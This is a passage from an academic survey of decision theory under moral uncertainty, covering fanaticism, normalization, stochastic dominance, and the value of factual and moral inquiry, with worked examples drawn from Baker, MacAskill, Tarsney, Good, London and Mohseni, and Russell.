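Some philosophers think that an agent may leave anything she knows to be false out of her calculations, even if her credence in it isn't quite zero. The mugger's victim plausibly knows that the mugger has no godlike powers, so she can keep her wallet. Baker argues that we can't rule out high-stakes moral theories in this way, because we don't know that every absolutist theory is false or that longtermism is false. Longtermism is the view that many of our choices matter enormously because of their effects on people in the far future.

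Amplified theories are even harder to exclude. On a universal scale, every moral theory has amplified copies that rank options the same way but multiply the stakes by a million, or by any other number. We usually assess a moral theory by its verdicts, explanations and simplicity, and an amplified copy does as well as the original on all three. By contrast, the hypothesis that the mugger is lying explains what he says much better than his story does.

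Baker also argues from the idea that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose a copy counts as fanatical if it multiplies the stakes by at least k. Someone who rejects the copy at exactly k for being fanatical would probably have judged a copy just below k the same way, even though that copy isn't fanatical. The judgement is therefore too unreliable to be knowledge. This argument covers only copies near the boundary, and the most dangerous ones are far beyond it. An argument that we can't know those are false has to appeal to their similarity to the original.

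MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the agent divide her credence among the copies by ordinary moral reasoning, changing her views no more than new arguments require. But the average stakes can be infinite even if her credences shrink as the stakes grow. Suppose half of her credence in a theory goes to a copy with twice the original stakes, a quarter to one with four times the stakes, an eighth to one with eight times, and so on. Each copy adds the original stakes to the average once more, so the average is infinite. Copies with lower stakes can't compensate, because stakes can't fall below zero. To keep the average finite, her credences must fall faster than the stakes rise, and it is hard to say what evidence about morality would justify one rate of decline over another.

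### Equal influence, or the agent's own desires

Normalization rescales the theories so that each has influence in proportion to its credence, which prevents any of them from dominating the decision. Baker objects that the agent then ignores real differences in stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a mock religion that advises people to take it easy. It seems obvious that she should put much more of her time and money into helping the poor than into leisure such as bowling, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

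MacAskill and colleagues use normalization only for theories that can't be compared, so they can avoid this result when comparisons are available. But a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the decision only when its stakes can be compared with those of other theories. Normalization also has no counterpart for uncertainty about facts, since nobody deciding whether to build a dam would rescale the stakes of a shower and a flood to give them equal influence.

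Makins, in a paper published the year after Baker's, avoids the problem by using the agent's own desires. The paper doesn't discuss Baker's arguments. Doug would ask how much he would want to avoid lying if he supposed that absolutism were true. He might find that he would still rather save ten people than avoid lying. If so, absolutism can't determine his decision, however wrong lying is according to the theory. An unlikely theory could still determine the decision of an agent with extreme desires, but Makins sees nothing wrong with that, since the desires are the agent's own.

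Makins acknowledges that this reply fails if judging an act to be wrong necessarily creates an overriding desire to avoid it, but few people's desires seem to work like that. The reply treats the two uncertainties alike, because the mugger's victim can also refuse him if her desire for astronomical value isn't proportional to its size. But someone who cares little about grave wrongs will avoid fanaticism just as easily.

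### The case for accepting fanaticism

The remedies may also fail because fanaticism is correct. Suppose someone can save a number of people for certain, and is offered the chance to save vastly more if she accepts a 1% reduction in her current probability of success. That seems a good exchange. If she accepts a similar offer 1,146 times, her chance of success falls below one in 100,000. To stop before then, she has to refuse one of the exchanges, however many more people it would save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas with showing that if utility is bounded, then at some point saving some number of lives with probability p is better than saving any finite number with probability 0.99p.

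Another argument is based on each person's prospects. Suppose we can either give a benefit worth 1 to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a benefit worth 2. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but the second option's benefit is twice as large. If we should choose the option with better prospects for everyone, we should give up a sure benefit to one person for a tiny chance of a huge total. The encyclopedia attributes related arguments about separate populations to Hayden Wilkinson, to Beckstead and Thomas, and to Russell.

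We can adapt the example to moral uncertainty. Suppose the second option is certain to give all million people something. If a theory with a credence of one in a million is true, it is worth 2 to each of them, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Each person again has the same probability of receiving something of value under either option, and its value would be greater under the second. But the conclusion follows only if a credence in a theory counts the same way as a chance of receiving a benefit. So someone who rejects the value-prospect principle can accept fanaticism about outcomes without accepting it about theories.

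Baker thinks accepting fanaticism would have absurd practical consequences. We would have to make searching for high-stakes theories a top priority, which would lead us to study comparative religion and mysticism, and then live by whichever infinite theory won. He counts this against MEC because rival approaches, such as My Favorite Theory, avoid fanaticism about theories. But they don't remove fanaticism about outcomes. Someone who follows only total utilitarianism and maximizes expected welfare still has to decide what to do about the mugger.

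### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes a weaker rule than maximizing an average, on which an option is rationally permissible unless an alternative stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, although the second is better when the coin lands heads. The mugger's victim may keep her wallet, because paying him makes a small loss almost certain and so doesn't dominate refusing.

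By itself, the rule permits too much. It doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney argues that it becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value in the world, because they are very uncertain what that total is apart from the effect of their own choice. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. It is better on average than doing nothing if the chance of saving them is above 25%. If the agent is 95% confident that the value of everything else is within 500 lives of zero, and her uncertainty follows a suitable long-tailed distribution, the act dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the act might instead save 2,000 people, it is better on average if the chance is above 0.025%, but it dominates only above about 0.3%.

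Tarsney thinks that in real life this background uncertainty covers a range of at least a billion lives. If so, a long shot with a probability below roughly one in a billion can't dominate saving one life for certain, however large the prize.

The definition of dominance also applies to moral theories, since it uses only the probability of reaching each level of choiceworthiness. It can handle theories that only rank options. Suppose one option has a 30% chance of the lowest rank and a 70% chance of the middle rank, while another has a 70% chance of the middle rank and a 30% chance of the highest. The second option dominates the first. But this assumes that a given rank on one theory matches the same rank on another, so the rule requires level comparability, though not a common unit.

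It gives less protection against extreme theories than one might expect. Without background uncertainty, neither option in the first table dominates, so the agent may choose either. But a credence of 0.00001 is far above one in a billion. If both theories share a background as uncertain as Tarsney suggests, the extreme option dominates, so the agent must choose it. Tarsney would probably accept this, since he has argued that dominance is more secure than our intuitions about such gambles.

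The results about background uncertainty also assume that the background is independent of what the agent's choice might achieve. That is reasonable when she is unsure whether a drug works and how much welfare distant galaxies contain. It is much less reasonable when she is unsure which moral theory is true, because the theory that determines the value of her act also determines the value of the welfare in those galaxies, and an inflated copy of a theory magnifies both.

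Some theories may have no background, because they count only the agent's own conduct. With the 500-life background, an act with an even chance of saving two people or causing one death dominates doing nothing. But suppose the agent has some credence in a theory that assigns the act the same possible values, 2 and −1, and has no background. On that theory, doing nothing is certain to score at least 0, while the act has only a 50% chance of doing so. A credence of about 0.3% in the theory is enough to stop the act from dominating, and a wider background lowers that threshold. Moral uncertainty can therefore remove the constraints that made the rule attractive for ordinary choices under factual uncertainty.

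## Learning about the facts and learning about values

So far, each agent has had to act on the credences she already has. Often she could delay the choice and try to improve her credences first. Jill might test her drugs, and Susan might read about the moral status of chimpanzees. We can further test how alike the two uncertainties are by asking whether delay benefits both agents in the same way.

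### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if the agent might learn something that would change her choice. Torsell (2024) reports in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated it in a 1931 paper.

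In Jill's case, either drug B or drug C is the cure. Drug A has a utility of 90 either way, while B and C each have an expected utility of 0. If a free test could identify the cure with certainty, she would prescribe the cure and get 100, so the test is worth 10. If the test is right 98% of the time, the drug it identifies has an expected utility of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 96, so the test is worth 6. If it is right only 90% of the time, that drug has an expected utility of 80, so she would prescribe A whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing.

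Learning the result can't be worth less than nothing to Jill. The core of Good's proof is that she can choose the option that is best given each possible result. She could also choose the same option every time, so being able to vary her choice can't make her do worse on average.

The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still leave you worse off in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which you think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 if it's sunny, 6 if it's windy and 1 if it's rainy. Going out averages 7, so you plan to stay in. If you learn that it isn't raining, the average rises to 10 and you go out. If it is windy, you then get 6 instead of 8.

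Good's proof depends on several conditions:

- The evidence costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Gathering it doesn't affect the events that determine how well each option turns out.
- The agent will learn exactly which of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities is true.
- She is certain that she will update by conditionalizing (adopting the credences she now has on the supposition of what she learns) and will then maximize expected utility.

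Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, show what can happen without the third condition. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions. A glance tells you the hand's position only to within one step, and you can't tell exactly which positions it has ruled out. If the hand is at 52, your evidence leaves 51, 52 and 53, so you become two thirds confident that the number is odd. A glance favors the wrong answer in this way at every position. If bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay $1, you would decline both before looking and buy the losing one afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether perception works this way, but moral reflection may well be similarly inexact, since people often can't say exactly what an argument has ruled out.

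### What moral inquiry is worth

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same calculation to moral information, which they define as any argument, experience or intuition that should change someone's credence in a fundamental moral claim. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision with the information minus that of the decision without it. Susan's best option now is to split the vial, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5. If she could find out whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts, she would give the whole vial to Charlotte if it does, with a choiceworthiness of 100, and to Anne if it doesn't, with a choiceworthiness of 50. The average is 75, so the information is worth 1.5.

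Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to spend. Malaria prevention would add a year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. A campaign against battery cages would give 3,800 hens a year outside a cage for every $100. The foundation's leader is 99% confident that a hen's year outside a cage has no value and 1% confident that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign is therefore worth 3.8 million human years on the second view and 38,000 on average, so she should fund malaria prevention. If she could learn which view is true, there would be a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaign and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years on average, and at $100 a year she should pay up to $3.7 million for it.

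No amount of reading would make her certain. If she thinks the balance of philosophical argument favors the correct view 90% of the time, studying the arguments is worth about $2.3 million. At 75%, it is worth about $300,000, and below about 73% it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever she read.

To get these figures, the leader has to assume that a year of healthy human life has the same value on both views. If she divided every value on the view that hens matter by ten, perfect information would be worth only about $370,000. The difficulty of comparing stakes across theories therefore affects how much she should inquire as well as what she should do.

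She must also foresee what she might conclude. The example allows two possible values for a hen's year, but someone who studies ethics may come across a view she has never considered, which she can't include in the calculation beforehand. For the views she can foresee, she needs credences and an estimate of her inquiry's reliability. Jill can check a test's record against patients who took the drug, but nobody has a list of settled answers to check moral philosophers against. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often study has changed one's mind. That measures how much opinions move, not whether they move towards the truth. Tarsney suggested to them that such changes may be a sign of overconfidence. They reply that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their views when they should.

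The leader also has to do what Podgorski recommended for Heloise and score inquiry on each view with the probabilities that would hold if that view were true. If she instead uses her overall credences, perfect inquiry has a 1% chance of leading her to fund the hens, whichever view she is using to score it. Inquiry then scores 99,000 on the view that hens don't matter and 137,000 on the view that they do. The average is 99,380, which is less than the 100,000 she can have without inquiring. A version of MEC that scored inquiry this way would therefore advise her to refuse the answer even if it were free.

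### Refining one's values

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) model reflection by someone who doesn't know what distinctions she will discover. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each sees only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Dividing the orange" covered several different acts, and one of them, giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker, is better for both.

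Their model uses Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and any proposition can be split into more specific ones. The agent starts with a coarse list of acts. She refines an act A by splitting it into two versions she had not distinguished before. Before the split, she has credences about the utilities u₁ and u₂ that the versions will turn out to have, and about the probability q of the first version given that she does A.

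London and Mohseni require her present valuation of A to equal the valuation she expects to have after reflection:

U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

They call this the refinement reflection principle. It excludes anyone who already expects to find that A is better or worse than she now thinks. The agent must also think the two versions might differ in value. If A is currently her best act, both versions have some probability, and refining does not itself lower her utility, then according to the theorem the expected utility of her best act after refining is strictly higher than it is now.

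Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She thinks reflection is equally likely to reveal versions worth 9 and 1 or two versions worth 5 each, and q is one half. The average is 5 either way, so the principle holds. But if the versions differ she can pick the better one, so she expects 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7. In general, she expects to gain from reflection whenever the versions might differ, because the larger of two unequal numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them. If reflection uses up something she values, such as time, she should keep refining until the expected gain from another round is less than that loss, assuming that each round is worth less than the last.

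Refinement can sometimes make it unnecessary to compare values. Someone torn between compassion and honesty may discover a version of an act that does better on both than every alternative. London and Mohseni prove that there is some chance of this if the agent already gives such discoveries a positive probability. The result is encouraging but not much stronger than this assumption.

London and Mohseni deny that refinement is a way of learning facts. Earlier work by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot treated an agent's values as an unknown quantity that she estimates from evidence. In London and Mohseni's model, her description of the acts themselves changes. They also point to games, where extra information can hurt a player because opponents respond to it. They prove that if one player refines an act in a simple zero-sum game, the best equilibrium has a positive total payoff on average,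 as long as the players think their refined payoffs may not be exactly opposed.

These results show that refinement differs from receiving evidence, but they don't show that refinement always concerns values. A traveler who realizes that "taking the train" covers a fast line and a slow one gains in the same way, though she has learned about railways. The gain comes from being able to choose between the versions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to doubts like Susan's. She could split "give the vial to Charlotte" into giving it when a chimpanzee's welfare counts and giving it when that welfare doesn't count. Those versions differ in value, but she can't choose between them. Moral inquiry is valuable to her for Good's reason, that it may lead her to treat a different patient.

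### Values that change under pressure

People's values also change because others flatter them, threaten them or wear them down. London and Mohseni set such changes aside. They say they are modeling how an agent specifies her existing commitments more precisely, not how her preferences are transformed. Their formal conditions only partly enforce this restriction.

Suppose a trustee values a grant at 5 and expects to value it at 8 after a week of being lobbied. Her present valuation differs from the one she expects to have, so the reflection principle fails and the theorem gives her no reason to undergo the lobbying.

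A change in values caused by pressure can pass the test if the trustee can't predict its direction. Suppose she expects to have dinner with a lobbyist who will praise one version of the grant and criticize the other, for reasons unrelated to their merits. Afterwards she will value the version he praises at 9 and the other at 1. If he is equally likely to praise either version, the average is still 5 and the versions differ, so both conditions hold. The theorem then implies that the dinner will raise her expected utility from 5 to 9. But the 9 is measured by the values she will have after the dinner. By her present values, the version he praises is worth 5 on average, so she gains nothing.

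She lacks a reason to trust each particular valuation she might end up with. If she thought that coming to value a version at 9 was a sign that it was worth 9, the gain would be real. The reflection principle restricts only the average of her later valuations, so they can satisfy it whether they come from insight or from arbitrary pressure.

Factual inquiry also requires trust in the process that changes one's beliefs. A pill that made Jill certain that B was the cure would not replace a test, and Good's theorem does not cover the pill because it requires her to conditionalize on evidence. But Jill can judge the pill and the test by a standard that neither will alter, whereas the trustee has to judge a process of moral change partly by values that the process may replace. Someone who expects to be talked out of a prejudice and someone who expects to be talked into one may predict equally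 large changes, and each may think her present view is sound.

### Why a cautious agent may refuse free facts

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent who weights chances by r(p) = p² can have reason to refuse free evidence, as an example from Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, shows. She holds one of 100 lottery tickets and chooses between two options:

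| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Gamble | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

This is Allais's choice between a sure million and a lottery, with smaller prizes. If she values dollars at face value, the gamble scores 990.1, so she again prefers the safe $1,000. Before choosing, she can find out for free whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble gives her a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which scores about 1,653, and she will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore gives her the same payoffs as choosing the gamble now, which she ranks below the safe option, so she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid finding out.

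Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) attributes such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence. If the ticket is number 1, what she learns will cost her $1,000. For an expected utility maximizer, the possible benefits always outweigh this risk, but for a risk-weighted agent they may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a proof by the economist Peter Wakker that every theory that violates the sure-thing principle leads to such refusals if the agent expects to choose by her later preferences. She could avoid the problem by resolving to take the safe option whatever she learned, and then sticking to that plan.

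Caution doesn't always lead an agent to refuse free evidence. An agent whose caution comes from a concave utility function still maximizes expected utility, so she accepts all free evidence that meets Good's conditions. The risk-weighted agent may not want partial information, but she would be glad to learn her exact ticket number, because she could then take the better option every time.

### Whether caution about values leads to refusing moral inquiry

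The calculation is the same if we replace the tickets with three value hypotheses, with credences of 1%, 10% and 89%, and the dollars with amounts of choiceworthiness. A risk-weighted agent would refuse a free inquiry that settled only whether the third hypothesis was true. She would welcome one that identified the true hypothesis, but moral inquiry rarely does that, so she may have this reason to refuse inquiry more often in ethics than in factual matters.

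The answer is different for James, the donor, if his caution takes the form of a square root. Under the pooled rule he maximizes expected utility over every combination of outcome and theory, so he accepts free information of both kinds. Under the two-stage rule he is cautious only about moral error, yet the information he may refuse is factual. Suppose his accountant has tossed a coin and will send the whole budget to the cause it selected. James can keep this arrangement or switch to a charity certain to be worth 1.5 on both theories. As before, the arrangement has a certainty equivalent of 2 while he doesn't know how the coin landed, so he keeps it. If he finds out, the certainty equivalent falls to 1, so he switches and gets 1.5, which by his own rule is worse than not finding out.

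He never has a reason of this kind to refuse free information about which theory is true. The two-stage rule treats theories the way expected utility theory treats states, with the square root as the utility function, so Good's argument applies. This holds even if the inquiry is unreliable, because the rule adds no penalty for the factual risk that the inquiry will go wrong.

| Rule, with risk-neutral theories | Free factual information | Free moral information |
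|---|---|---|
| MEC, scored as Podgorski recommends | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pooled, square root | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pooled, p² | May refuse | May refuse |
| Two-stage, square root | May refuse | Accepts |
| Two-stage, p² | May refuse | May refuse |

The table assumes that the agent has no doubts about her own attitude to risk. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) considers Rita, who has such doubts. She can keep a sticker worth 32 or exchange it for an even chance of a mug worth 96. She thinks it equally likely that she ought to maximize expected utility and that she ought to weight chances by p². An oracle will tell her for free which theory is right, and she will then follow it.

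| | Expected utility | Risk weighting, p² | Average | Average, each theory scored as if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking ranks below gambling on both theories and on their plain average. On expected utility theory, for example, asking means a 50% chance that Rita will then follow the wrong theory and keep the sticker. The last column shows the values after the same correction as in the foundation's case, and there asking ranks best.

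Even with the correction, Rita may not want free facts. If she were 95% confident in risk weighting, the corrected average would score the lottery gamble at about 995, just below the safe $1,000, and she would refuse to learn whether her ticket was one of the first eleven. Russell shows more generally that an agent can't, as a rule, always prefer to know the answers to both normative and empirical questions.
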